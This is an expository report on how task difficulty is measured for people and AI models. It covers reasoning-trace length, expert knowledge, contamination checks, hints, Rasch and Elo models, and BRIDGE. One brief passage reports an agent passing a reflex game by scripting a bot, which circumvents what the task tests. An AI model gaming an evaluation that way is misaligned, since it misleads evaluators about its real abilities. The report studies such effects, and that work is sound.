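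People and models also slow down on similar cases in tasks that have no formal method. In *AI Reasoning Effort Mirrors Human Decision Time on Content Moderation Tasks*, Davidson (2025) asked 1,854 people which of two invented social media posts was more likely to break a platform's rules, and gave three models the same pairs. When neither post contained a slur, or both contained the same one, people took 4.5 seconds longer and the models used many more tokens. But the overall relationship was weak. When a model's token count was one standard deviation higher, people took only about one second longer, compared with a median decision time of 11.2 seconds.

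#### Why similar costs don't imply similar steps

These correlations don't show that people and models solve the problems in the same way. The school method of multiplication and Karatsuba's method both need more steps for longer numbers, so their step counts would correlate strongly even though the procedures differ. Hu and Wang describe a similar objection that Dujmović made to the original study, comparing people and models to birds and cars. De Varda and colleagues replied that the correlation is a fact worth explaining, and didn't claim that the underlying processes match.

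Other critics doubt that token counts measure effort at all. Hu and Wang report that Vankov and colleagues found long traces for sums as simple as 2 + 2. Vankov and colleagues also changed a model's reasoning-effort setting and saw little effect on accuracy in five of six tasks. This second result would be strong evidence only if the setting had greatly changed how much the model wrote, and when Hu and Wang tried the low, medium and high settings, trace length hardly changed on arithmetic and changed only modestly on other problems.

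*Performative Thinking?* gives a clearer example of long output on easy problems. Its small model had learned to solve mazes by copying the steps of a search algorithm. On 100 grids with no walls, the model found a valid path only five times, and on some of the easiest it kept writing until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens. The empty grids were easy for the algorithm but unlike the mazes in the model's training data. Large reasoning models have much broader training, so they may not fail in the same way.

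#### Long successes and long failures

People and models also differ in what they do when they get stuck. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Wang (2026) reanalysed data from the original study and the experiments behind it. On the ARC puzzles, the rank correlation between human time and trace length was only 0.16 to 0.30 for the five reasoning models with enough data. When Wang compared attempts at the same puzzle, people's successful attempts lasted about a quarter longer than their failed ones, while the models' failed attempts had longer traces than their successful ones.

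Many of the people who failed had probably stopped early. The median number of changes to the grid was 16 in the quickest quarter of failed attempts and 79 in the slowest. Controlling for the number of changes roughly halved the time gap between successes and failures.

The finding about models is weaker because each model attempted each puzzle only once. Wang was therefore comparing different models on the same puzzle, and some models may both write more and fail more often. The pattern also depended on the kind of problem and the statistical method. On relational reasoning problems, successful attempts were longer for both people and models when Wang analysed the two groups separately, but not for models in the joint analysis.

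*OckBench* (2025), a benchmark that measures how many tokens models use, tested nine settings of OpenAI models. Token use generally rose as problems became harder, but it varied widely on problems the models rarely solved. Evaluators who use token counts to estimate human time should therefore separate failed traces from successful ones and expect the estimates to be least reliable for the hardest tasks.

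### Time, failures and steps in learning systems

Online courses provide many more human attempts per task than an evaluator can usually collect. *Measuring Difficulty of Introductory Programming Tasks* (Effenberger, Čechák and Pelánek, 2019) compared two measures across four sets of programming exercises: the median time of correct solutions and the failure rate, the share of students who started a task and never finished it.

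In RoboMission, where students steer a robot around a grid by assembling blocks of code, the two measures ranked tasks in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.90. In two sets of exercises where students programmed a turtle to draw shapes, the correlations were 0.56 and 0.57. In a set of exercises that students typed in Python, the correlation was only 0.22. It may be so low because some Python exercises take a while to write but nearly all students solve them, while others depend on an idea that students either think of quickly or never think of.

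The researchers also tested how well a RoboMission task's content predicted its difficulty. They scored content by the number of programming concepts, loops and conditions, and lines in the solution. They scored difficulty by combining failure rate, solving time, the number of edits and the number of times students ran their programs. The correlation was 0.73, so tasks with longer and more elaborate solutions were usually harder. The exceptions included tasks that needed no advanced concepts but whose sequence of actions was hard to find. Students probably spent much of their time on those tasks in attempts they abandoned, which don't add to the length of the finished solution.

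Solving time had two practical advantages over failure rate. It needed fewer students to produce a stable ranking of tasks, probably because a time carries more information than a pass or fail, although this generally still took a few hundred attempts per task. It was also less sensitive to students who were just looking around. When Effenberger and colleagues ignored the first nine tasks each student attempted, median times hardly changed, but failure rates fell noticeably in the exercises with a fixed order. METR's typical four attempts per task are far too few for this kind of analysis, but its professionals are paid, which gives them a reason to try.

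### Finding out where the time went

An evaluator can learn much more from a timed attempt by logging what the person did. Suppose a 60-minute attempt consists of 10 minutes reading, 30 on approaches that failed, 12 on the final solution and 8 waiting for tests to run. The rating would still be an hour, but the log would show that half of it was failed search and that someone with the right approach might need 30 minutes. Kwa and colleagues' recordings of METR's contractors show that this is feasible, since they revealed how much of the time on short tasks was spent on instructions. The keystroke times above can give a rough idea of how much of the 12 minutes on the final solution was typing.

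Asking people to think aloud can fill some of the gaps in the log. For example, it can show whether a person is comparing approaches or rereading the instructions. Talking may slow people down, so the evaluator should also time some people working silently and use those times for the rating.

On a routine task with a known sequence of actions, experienced people should take fairly similar amounts of time. A wide spread in times suggests that the task involves search, but it can also mean that some people were more skilled or already knew the method. Giving the same people several tasks of the same kind helps to separate these explanations. Someone who is quick at all of them probably has more skill or knowledge, while someone who is quick at one and slow at the next may have been lucky the first time.

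## How the solver's knowledge changes the difficulty

Two people who reason equally well can take very different times over the same problem if one of them already knows something about it. Crystallised knowledge can save a solver work in four ways:

- Someone who has met the problem before may remember the answer and have nothing left to work out.
- A known result can replace several steps with one. Anyone who remembers the formula for solving quadratic equations can skip its derivation.
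- Recognising the type of problem tells the solver which method to try. When a program's total is out by exactly one, an experienced programmer looks first at where the loop starts and stops.
- A solver who doesn't know the method may still know enough to rule out many of the possibilities.

Ruling out possibilities can save a lot of time. In the earlier example of six moves with three options each, a solver who started again after every failure needed 365 one-minute attempts on average, or about six hours. Suppose she knows from experience how to make three of the six choices. Only 3³ = 27 sequences remain, and the average falls to (1 + 27)/2 = 14 minutes, which is 96% less. If she can instead only rule out one of the three options at every choice, 2⁶ = 64 sequences remain and the average is about 33 minutes.

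Mistaken knowledge slows her down only a little. If one of the three choices she thinks she knows is wrong, none of the 27 sequences works. She spends 27 minutes finding this out and then has 702 sequences left to try, so on average she takes about a quarter of an hour longer than someone who knew nothing. This assumes that she is willing to doubt what she thinks she knows, because otherwise she never solves the problem.

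### A contest problem with and without a lemma

Problem 11 of the 2018 AIME I asks for the smallest positive whole number n such that 3ⁿ ends in 01 when written in base 143. The last two digits in base 143 give the remainder on division by 143² = 20,449, so the answer is the smallest n for which 20,449 divides 3ⁿ − 1.

A solver who knows no theory can start from 3 and keep multiplying by 3, subtracting 20,449 whenever possible, until the result is 1. That takes 194 multiplications. At 20 seconds each, they would take just over an hour, in a contest that allows three hours for 15 problems.

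Many contestants know a shortcut called the lifting-the-exponent lemma. In the form needed here, it applies to an odd prime p that divides a − 1. The number of times p divides aᵐ − 1 is then the number of times it divides a − 1 plus the number of times it divides m. Since 143 = 11 × 13, the solver needs 3ⁿ − 1 to be divisible twice by 11 and twice by 13:

1. The first power of 3 that leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 13 is 3³ = 27, so n must be a multiple of 3, say 3m. As 27 − 1 = 26 contains only one 13, the lemma requires m to supply the other. So n must be a multiple of 39.
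2. The first power of 3 that leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 11 is 3⁵ = 243. As 243 − 1 = 242 = 2 × 11² already contains two 11s, n only has to be a multiple of 5.
3. The smallest number that is a multiple of both 39 and 5 is 195.

A practised contestant could probably write this out in two or three minutes.

Someone who has never heard of the lemma can still avoid the long multiplication. The first four powers of 27 leave remainders of 27, 53, 79 and 105 when divided by 13² = 169, and a solver who writes these down may notice that they go up by 26 each time. If the pattern holds, the 13th power leaves the same remainder as 1 + 13 × 26 = 339, which is 1. The pattern does hold, because 26² is a multiple of 169, so only the first two terms matter when the solver expands (1 + 26)ᵐ. Finding this in effect means rediscovering the lemma for one case, which could take a minute or the whole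 three hours.

Other knowledge besides the lemma also helps. Contestants who have met problems about final digits will think of remainders straight away. Knowing that they can treat 11 and 13 separately saves them from working with five-digit numbers. A student who has practised on the 2018 paper may remember the answer, 195.

### Chess masters on real and random positions

Chase and Simon (1973) measured the effect of such knowledge in chess. In *Perception in Chess*, they showed a master, a strong amateur and a beginner positions for five seconds each and asked them to rebuild the positions from memory. In middle-game positions with 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly at the first attempt, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had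 done on the real positions.

They favoured the explanation that a master sees familiar groups of pieces, or "chunks", and remembers each group as a single item. If short-term memory holds about five items and a master can recall 20 or more pieces, each chunk must contain four or five. The players' timing fitted this explanation, because they put down several related pieces in quick succession, then paused for two seconds or more before the next group.

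Remembering whole games made little difference to how many pieces the master recalled. In a further test, the master recognised four of nine positions and recalled 83% of the pieces in those, compared with 79% in the other five.

Chase and Simon also describe earlier work by the psychologist Adriaan de Groot on how players choose moves, which is a different task from rebuilding a position. De Groot found that masters consider about as many possibilities as weaker players, perhaps fewer, but better ones. Weaker players spend much of their time working out the consequences of bad moves. Counting the moves a player considers would therefore miss most of the master's advantage.

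The 1973 experiment had only one player at each level, so it could not detect small differences. In *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (1996), Gobet and Simon gathered 13 comparisons of strong and weak players on random boards. The strongest group did better in 12 of them, and the exception was Chase and Simon's. The advantage was small, about one extra piece per 400 chess rating points, compared with five on real positions. Gobet and Simon suggest that random boards contain a few familiar patterns by chance, and that masters know more patterns. Scrambling a task therefore removes most of an expert's advantage but may not remove all of it.

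*Expert Chess Memory*, a later replication, confirmed that a two-second pause marks the boundary between chunks, but the masters it tested used substantially larger chunks than the master in the 1973 study. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a single step is the same size, even among masters.

### Maintainers and contractors

Programmers also acquire knowledge of a particular project. Kwa and colleagues took several real issues from one of METR's code repositories and timed both its maintainers and outside contractors as they worked on them. Maintainers scored the results, giving 1 to a solution they could accept as it stood, 0.75 to one with minor flaws and 0.25 to one that needed changes first. The table shows both groups' times on the four issues and the average score of OpenAI's o1, the newest of the three AI models tested.

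| Issue | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Ratio | Contractor's score | o1's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 16.2 | 1 | 0.875 |
| 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 5.7 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 9-2 | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 13.8 | 1 | 0.85 |
| 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 18.6 | 0.75 | 0 |

Kwa and colleagues summarise the gap as 5 to 18 times, which closely matches the individual results. The true gap on issue 8 is probably larger than the measured one, because the contractor's solution wasn't ready to use after 113 minutes. On issue 9-2, the contractor worked on a slightly different version of the task.

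The contractors took 76, 93, 64 and 88 minutes longer than the maintainers. This looks like a roughly fixed amount of time spent finding their way around an unfamiliar project, rather than the general slowness that the ratios suggest. If the extra time were fixed, a task that takes a maintainer eight hours would take a contractor a little over nine, whereas a ratio of 16 would make it 128. Four issues are too few to settle this, and longer tasks may well require more knowledge of the project.

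The contractors often didn't know the tools. One question was what DVC is (a program for managing data and the steps that process it). The AI models knew the tools but had trouble with the wider context of the code. Issue 11 required only simple comments in ten files, but none of the three models completed it in about 30 runs. Three of the issues took a maintainer five minutes each, but o1 nearly always solved two of them and never solved the third.

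These models date from 2024, and newer ones may cope much better with a large codebase. But the gap between contractors and maintainers doesn't depend on the models, and it affects what "expert time" means. In METR's ratings, an expert is someone who knows the field but not the project. A task that takes such a person an hour and a half may take the maintainer five minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the contractors' times predicted the models' success reasonably well, but the maintainers' times did not.

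People sometimes have to refresh their general knowledge of the field, too. In Kwa and colleagues' recordings of other tasks, people spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things like how to forward a network port. A published human time is therefore easier to interpret if the evaluator reports which tools the person used regularly, as well as their years of work experience.

### Tasks that people and AI systems find hard

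Results from computer use show a similar mismatch on a larger set of tasks. In *OSWorld 2.0*, 76.3% of the longest tasks were hard for AI agents, but so were 57.4% of the mid-length tasks and 44.4% of those that take a person under 30 minutes.

The percentage for the quick tasks is based on only nine tasks. With 108 tasks in the benchmark, the percentages correspond to 29 of 38 long tasks, 35 of 61 medium ones and 4 of 9 quick ones. If the nine quick tasks were a random sample of such tasks, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 79%. Annotators also estimated the human times, using broad ranges such as 10 to 30 minutes. The result shows that some quick tasks are hard for agents, but it is poor evidence of what share of them are.

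Knowledge explains only part of the mismatch. The drifting pop-up window is hard for agents that see the screen as occasional pictures, however much they know about pop-ups. Agents can also turn a task into a different one. One task was the Chrome browser's dinosaur game, which tests a person's reflexes by making them press a key in time to jump over obstacles. GPT-5.5 made it a programming exercise and got a passing score by writing a script that read the pixels and pressed the keys.

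AI agents also differ in which tasks they find hard. On six tasks with constantly changing screens, GPT-5.5 had an average partial score of 57.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 4.7%. On 22 tasks that involved following a tutorial, Sonnet scored higher, at 43.5% to GPT-5.5's 37.5%. A task's difficulty "for AI" is an average over the agents the evaluator tested. An evaluator with results from many agents can use statistics to look for differences between them.

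The extreme case is a pocket calculator with an eight-digit display, which gives the exact answer to any multiplication of whole numbers if the result fits on the display. It computes 7,919 × 9,973 = 78,976,187 at once, while a person using the school method needs 16 single-digit multiplications and perhaps two minutes. But it can't display the nine-digit answer to 10,000 × 10,000, which a child can work out in her head.

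Human time puts these two problems in the wrong order for the calculator. Someone who plotted its success rate against human time would find a failure at one second and a success at two minutes, and could not use the plot to predict its other results. The number of digits in the answer predicts all of its results. AI models are far less extreme, since tasks that take people longer are usually harder for models too. But the calculator example shows that evaluators have to check how human time relates to difficulty for a machine on each kind of task.

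### Whether knowledge should count

The calculator also raises the question of how much credit a system deserves for built-in skill. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argues that a high score on a task is, by itself, weak evidence of intelligence. With unlimited built-in knowledge or training data, developers can produce as much skill at a task as they like, and the score won't show how badly the system does at anything else. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how different the new tasks are from the old ones. He based the ARC puzzles on this definition, and they are meant to require only knowledge close to what people are born with.

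The newest version, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), applies the idea using small games that come without rules or a stated goal. It counts every action an agent takes on its first exposure to a game, including those used to learn how the game works. The score for each completed level is the square of the agent's efficiency relative to a human baseline. If the baseline is 40 actions and an agent takes 80, its efficiency is 50% and it scores 25% for that level.

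*Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) accepts that action counts reveal differences that success rates don't show, but argues that human-like efficiency shouldn't define good reasoning. A person and a model may take similar actions without having formed the same ideas about the problem.

A more basic objection is that the source of a skill may not matter to someone who wants to predict what a system can do. A hospital that needs X-rays read accurately has little reason to care whether a system learned from a thousand examples or a hundred million. An AI system that can break into a company's network is no less dangerous if it memorised the method.

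Which of them is right depends on how closely the future tasks resemble the ones the system has learned from. Suppose system A solves 90% of familiar tasks and 20% of unfamiliar ones, while system B solves 70% and 60%. A is the better choice if more than two-thirds of the work is familiar, and B is better if less is. But A would score higher on a benchmark of familiar tasks even when B is the better choice. A company choosing an AI system for routine work can reasonably ignore Chollet's argument, but anyone forecasting whether AI will make discoveries needs to consider it.

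Evaluators who want to predict performance at work can't entirely ignore what the solver already knows, because training can target the kinds of task in their benchmarks. METR points out that developers can use any automatically marked task as a training environment. This makes it hard to build a benchmark of such tasks that doesn't overstate how well models will do on real work, which usually can't be marked automatically.

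It is also hard to say what counts as the agent when measuring its efficiency. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September 2026 with ARC Prize's standard software, which lets a model keep notes. EconoTimes (2026) reports that it scored 99.9% with a "provider adapter". Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that by December its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had scored 100% with an adapter.

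OpenAI had already explained a similar gap for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The two settings let the model keep its earlier reasoning and condense it when it became too long. With them, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first. Much of the difficulty apparently came from the model losing what it had worked out a few moves earlier. Knowledge that an agent picks up during a task can matter as much as what it knew at the start, so a difficulty rating for an AI agent should specify the software around the model.

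### Testing for recall

Knowledge is hard to separate from reasoning because most solutions mix the two. The solver who noticed remainders rising by 26 was reasoning, but explaining the pattern required an expansion learned at school. An agent may have seen the exact problem, the same problem with other numbers, a different problem with the same method, or only the separate ideas that the method combines. Nobody can say at which point recall ends, but an evaluator can measure how far an agent's success extends beyond what it has probably seen.

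The most direct approach is to use new problems. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the plan to build hundreds of never-before-seen environments for ARC-AGI-3, and the METR issues in the table above came from recent internal work that the models couldn't have trained on. But a new kind of problem doesn't stay unfamiliar for long. Faisal reports that the winning score on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year. Because the puzzles were private, the rise needn't involve leaked answers. Teams had more time to develop systems for that kind of puzzle, and the score alone can't show how well their methods would work on other kinds.

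#### Changing a problem the agent may know

Rewording a problem tests whether an agent depends on its original form, but it can also change the difficulty. For example, the contest problem could ask directly for the smallest n such that 20,449 divides 3ⁿ − 1. The answer would still be 195, but the solver would no longer have to work out what the digits in base 143 mean.

Changing the problem can also help show whether a solver is misapplying a lemma or recalling a memorised answer. Suppose an evaluator changes the base from 143 to 44. Since 44² = 11² × 2⁴, 3ⁿ − 1 must now be divisible by 11² and 2⁴. The factor 11² still requires n to be a multiple of 5. The smallest power of 3 that is one more than a multiple of 16 is 3⁴ = 81, so n must also be a multiple of 4, and the answer is 20. The lemma doesn't apply to the prime 2, and a solver who uses it anyway will conclude that n must be a multiple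 of 8 and answer 40. A solver who has memorised the original answer will say 195.

A lower success rate on the changed task doesn't prove that the agent was relying on memory, because the new version may be harder for everyone. The evaluator needs a comparison group that can't have seen the original. If that group's success rate falls from 70% to 60% while the agent's falls from 95% to 60%, the change in difficulty might explain 10 points of the agent's 35-point drop, leaving 25 unexplained.

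Another option is to keep the problem but ask the solver to use the solution differently. *PotARCin* (2026) does this with the original ARC puzzles, on which leading models now score close to the maximum. It tests whether an agent that has inferred a puzzle's rule can also use the rule in closely related tasks. If the agent can't, its correct answer to the original puzzle was weaker evidence of understanding than it seemed.

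#### Checking for leaked answers

Evaluators can reduce the risk of leaks by keeping tasks private, as METR does with most of HCAST. Developers can also search their training data for the text of a task. An outsider without access to the data can test for a leak by removing essential information from the task. For example, nobody can solve the contest problem if it doesn't mention the base. An agent that still answers 195 has almost certainly seen the problem before, because AIME answers can be any whole number from 0 to 999 and a lucky guess is unlikely. An immediate correct answer to the full problem is weaker evidence, because models can work out some answers without writing down any steps.

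Comparing public and private tasks is easier but can mislead. About 15% of METR's suite is public, and METR (2026) recalculated time horizons without those tasks. Most models' results hardly changed, but Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell by 40%. METR traced the drop to the model's high scores on RE-Bench, which appeared legitimate. Removing the public tasks had also removed some long tasks that the model was good at, so the drop probably wasn't caused by leaked answers. A fairer comparison would match public and private tasks by subject and length.

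#### Giving hints

Evaluators can measure how much information an agent lacks by the length of the hint it needs. They write a series of hints of increasing length and find the shortest one with which the agent reaches a chosen success rate.

This is easy to calculate for the six-move search. Telling the solver which of three equally likely options is right gives her log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information. Suppose she has 30 minutes, enough for 30 attempts.

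| Choices revealed | Information in bits | Sequences left | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 729 | 4% |
| One | 1.6 | 243 | 12% |
| Two | 3.2 | 81 | 37% |
| Three | 4.8 | 27 | 100% |

To succeed at least 50% of the time, the solver needs a hint about three choices, or 4.8 bits. A solver who already knows one of those choices needs only 3.2 bits.

Real hints are harder to measure because their length depends on what the agent already understands. "Lift the exponent" may be enough for a contestant who has studied the lemma, but someone who has never heard of it will need the full statement and perhaps an example. The same three words would point a solver towards the wrong answer in base 44.

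The choice of hints matters just as much. The shortest useful hint for the original problem is its answer, "195". AIME problems have only 1,000 possible answers, so an answer contains less than 10 bits, and no AIME problem could need a longer hint, however hard it was. An evaluator can exclude hints that simply give the answer by requiring one hint to work on several versions of the problem. For example, "Treat each prime factor separately" is useful in both base 143 and base 44, but "195" is useful in only one.

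Even then, a cleverer writer might find a shorter hint, so the measured length is an upper bound. Evaluators can make comparisons fairer by fixing the hints in advance and giving every agent the same series. People remember earlier hints, while an AI model can start afresh at each level, so human and model results are comparable only if the model also receives the hints cumulatively or different people attempt each level. Someone also has to understand the solution well enough to write the hints, so they can't be used on a problem that nobody has solved.

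## Estimating difficulty from who solves what

Item response models estimate difficulty from agents' successes and failures. They assume that each outcome depends on the agent's ability and the task's difficulty. A strong agent will probably solve an easy task and fail a hard one, so each result is evidence about both the agent and the task.

### The Rasch model and Elo ratings

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the simplest of these models in 1960. Ge and colleagues used its formula for their coding benchmarks:

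P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty))).

An agent whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. If its ability is 1 higher than the difficulty, its chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or 73%. The table shows the formula's results for three agents and three tasks.

| Agent | Task of difficulty 0 | Task of difficulty 2 | Task of difficulty 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (ability 0) | 50% | 12% | 2% |
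| B (ability 1) | 73% | 27% | 5% |
| C (ability 3) | 95% | 73% | 27% |

In practice the evaluator works backwards from the success rates. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and their natural logarithm, called the logit, equals ability minus difficulty. B's rates of 73% and 27% on the two easier tasks give logits of 1 and −1, so those tasks are 2 logits apart. C's rates of 95% and 73% on the same tasks give logits of 3 and 1, also 2 apart. Because every agent's results give the same gap, the evaluator can test weak agents on easy tasks and strong agents on hard ones and still put all the tasks on one scale.

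Chess players will recognise the idea from Elo ratings. Ignoring draws, a player's chance of winning is

P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − player's rating)/400)),

which is the Rasch formula in different units. One logit is about 174 Elo points.

Some online courses use the Elo system to rate learners and exercises as if they were playing each other. *Steering Recommendations and Visualising Its Impact* (2023) explains that after each attempt, both ratings change in proportion to how surprising the result was. A learner with a 73% chance of solving an exercise gains 0.27 times a fixed constant by solving it and loses 0.73 times that constant by failing. The exercise's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. *Adaptation of the Multi-Concept Multivariate Elo Rating System* (2024) cites a comparison in which Elo and a Rasch fit gave nearly identical question difficulties.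 Elo is convenient when learners improve as they go, but an evaluator with a fixed set of AI results can estimate all the abilities and difficulties at once.

### What the record has to contain

Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the percentages in the table unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary. This is a problem only when the solvers fall into groups that have no tasks in common. Suppose A and B attempt only spreadsheet tasks, while C and D attempt only proofs. The evaluator can rank the tasks within each set, but the data can't show whether the proofs are harder than the spreadsheet tasks, because adding the same number to the difficulty of every proof and to the abilities of C and D wouldn't change any prediction.

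An agent that attempts both sets links them. Several such agents are better than one, because a single agent that is unusually good at proofs would make all the proofs look easy. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, linked 38 benchmarks this way, using only models with scores on at least four of them. The 179 models they included had 1,324 scores in total, about a fifth of the possible pairings of model and benchmark.

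Each task also needs a mix of successes and failures. Suppose A, B and C each try a new task once and all fail. If its difficulty were 1, the chance of three failures would be only 4%. At a difficulty of 3 the chance is 42%, at 5 it is 86%, and at 10 it is 99.9%. The failures are good evidence against any difficulty below about 1.1, but they keep getting more likely as difficulty rises, so they give only a lower bound. Likewise, a task that everyone solves has only an upper bound.

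Statistical software will usually still estimate a difficulty for such a task, because analysts build in a mild preference for moderate values, but the estimate depends more on that preference than on the task. The problem is milder for tasks that are nearly unsolved. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the hardest benchmarks, on which most models had scored close to zero.

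*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 AI models on 667 questions from the US medical licensing exam. For 75.6% of the questions, at least 90% of the models answered correctly, which leaves very little evidence for ranking these easy questions by difficulty.

### When tasks are hard for AI but not for people

Giving each task a single difficulty works only if agents broadly agree on which tasks are hard. Suppose people solve two tasks equally often, but an AI model solves one 95% of the time and the other 10%. The model's logits are ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 and ln(0.10/0.90) = −2.20, so the tasks differ in difficulty by 5.1 logits for the model but are equally difficult for people.

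If the evaluator gives both tasks the difficulty that fits people's results, the best-fitting ability for the AI predicts a 52.5% success rate on each task, which is off by 42.5 percentage points. Statisticians call these errors residuals, and large ones show that a single difficulty number per task isn't enough.

On real exams, question difficulty for AI models can differ greatly from difficulty for students. Li and colleagues fitted a Rasch model to the AI models' answers and compared the resulting difficulties with those from tests on students. The rank correlation was only 0.13 for the medical exam and 0.39 for the mathematics part of the SAT, an American college admission test. Of the third of medical questions that students found hardest, 70.4% were each solved by over 90% of the models, barely less than the share for the whole exam. The reverse was rare, as most of the models failed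 at most 1.3% of the questions that were easiest for people in any exam. The correlation is weak partly because the models' scores were nearly perfect, which left few differences in difficulty to rank.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, had far more data, with results from over 4,000 models on each of six datasets. They also found mostly weak correlations between difficulty for AI and human-based measures, though these included school grade and expert ratings rather than how often people succeed. Agreement is closer in contest mathematics, where *RIDE* (2025) reports a rank correlation of −0.52 between human difficulty ratings and the models' average accuracy.

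#### Adding a dimension or separating the groups

A single task with a large residual may just have a wrong answer key, so the evaluator should check it before changing the model. If a whole class of tasks is unexpectedly hard for a whole class of agents, she can give each agent two abilities, such as reasoning and vision, and give each task a weight for both:

logit of success = w₁ × reasoning + w₂ × vision − difficulty.

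The second ability is worth adding if it clearly improves predictions of results that she kept out of the fit.

Benchmark scores give borderline support for a second dimension of ability. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than their single scale predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that one dimension captures about half of the variation in benchmark scores and that a second is barely distinguishable from noise. The five models that scored highest on the second dimension were all versions of Claude, and they tended to be good at agentic tasks and weak at vision and advanced mathematics.

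One drawback of adding a second ability is that tasks no longer have a single order from easy to hard. A diagram puzzle may be easier than a proof for one agent and harder for another. Fitting the model also takes more data, because several pairs of abilities may explain a sparse record equally well.

Fitting people and AI models separately keeps a single order within each group. But the two scales then have unrelated zero points, so the evaluator can't tell whether a given person is more able than a given model. To align the scales, she would have to know that certain tasks are equally hard for both groups, and she can't learn that from either fit.

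### BRIDGE: from AI results to human time

Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, tried to convert latent difficulty into human time, so that evaluators could rate new tasks in hours without timing anyone. They collected AI results on METR's original 170 tasks and four other benchmarks, which filled 51% of the grid of models and tasks. Their item response model gives each task a slope, a, as well as a difficulty:

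P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(ability − difficulty))).

On a task with a steep slope, a small increase in ability makes a large difference to the success rate.

They then fitted a straight line relating the difficulty of METR's tasks to the logarithm of their human times. Difficulty accounted for 81% of the variation, and each extra unit of difficulty meant 2.26 times as much human time. A task three units harder than a ten-minute task should therefore take a person about 115 minutes. The match is impressive, though the wide range of METR's tasks, from seconds to many hours, helps. Nguyen and Fithian also found that the relationship in METR's data isn't straight everywhere.

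#### Accuracy on other benchmarks

A better test uses benchmarks whose human times weren't used to fit the line. One is Cybench, a set of hacking challenges from competitions that records how long the first human solution took. There, 92.3% of the predictions were between half and twice the recorded time, but the predictions explained only 45% of the variation. If most of the challenges took similar times, guessing one typical time for all of them would also have put many predictions within a factor of two. The first solution is also the fastest of many attempts, so even a perfect conversion to METR's kind of human time might overshoot it. Liu and colleagues left out the challenges that no model had solved, for the reason given above, so the result doesn't extend to the hardest ones.

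On SWE-bench Verified, the predictions rose with the annotators' time bands and matched them better than direct estimates by Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 did. But the bands are also estimates, and when METR contractors attempted a few of the repairs, those in the shortest band took them much longer than the annotators had estimated.

Liu and colleagues treated submitting a valid entry, beating the median and winning a medal in MLE-bench's machine-learning competitions as three separate tasks. The predicted times were much shorter for a valid entry than for a medal. This is a weak test of the predictions, because every medal-winning entry is also valid, so a medal could hardly have had the shorter predicted time.

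The predictions look worst on GDPval, OpenAI's set of professional tasks from 44 occupations. They cluster around 4 to 15 minutes, whereas OpenAI put the average task at about seven hours of expert work. This gap is very large, even though an average can be well above the most common value. Lenient marking may explain part of it, since Gemini 3 Pro judged the work without an expert's answer for comparison. Professional documents may also be much easier for AI models than software tasks that take people equally long. If so, no single line can convert difficulty into human time for both.

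Some benchmarks have few or no models in common, which adds to the uncertainty. Only six models in Liu and colleagues' list attempted both METR's tasks and SWE-bench Verified, and none attempted both METR's tasks and GDPval, so the GDPval times depend on indirect comparisons through other benchmarks. When Liu and colleagues deleted 70% of the results at random to test the effect of missing data, the new difficulty estimates still had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the originals. But random deletion removes results evenly across benchmarks, so it doesn't test the effect of particular pairs of benchmarks having few or no models in common.

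BRIDGE estimates the trend in AI time horizons better than their level. It puts the doubling time at about six months, close to METR's seven, though the two results aren't independent because BRIDGE uses METR's human times. It estimates a horizon of roughly two hours for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model it covers. METR's figure for that model was 293 minutes, or nearly five hours, according to Gregory Lewis (2026) in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*.

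### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index does not use human time. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it combines 41 benchmarks. It uses the same formula as BRIDGE, treating each benchmark as a single task and using the average score in place of a success rate. Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, so the units have no meaning outside the index. Epoch AI calls a score on its own "an abstract number" and publishes curves that convert it into expected benchmark results.

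When benchmarks have different slopes, which one is harder can depend on the model. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the index. ARC-AGI has the steeper slope. A model with an index score of 140 should get 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should get 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore harder for the weaker model but easier for the stronger one. This can't happen in a Rasch model, where all slopes are equal.

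Because the index needs no human times, it can include any benchmark that enough models have attempted, and so can cover a far wider range of subjects than METR's suite. Epoch AI found that a single scale fits these subjects fairly well. The median correlation was 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories and 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category. Nguyen and Fithian describe a drawback, which is that the index is harder to interpret. A manager who can picture a two-hour task cannot picture a benchmark with a difficulty of 145.

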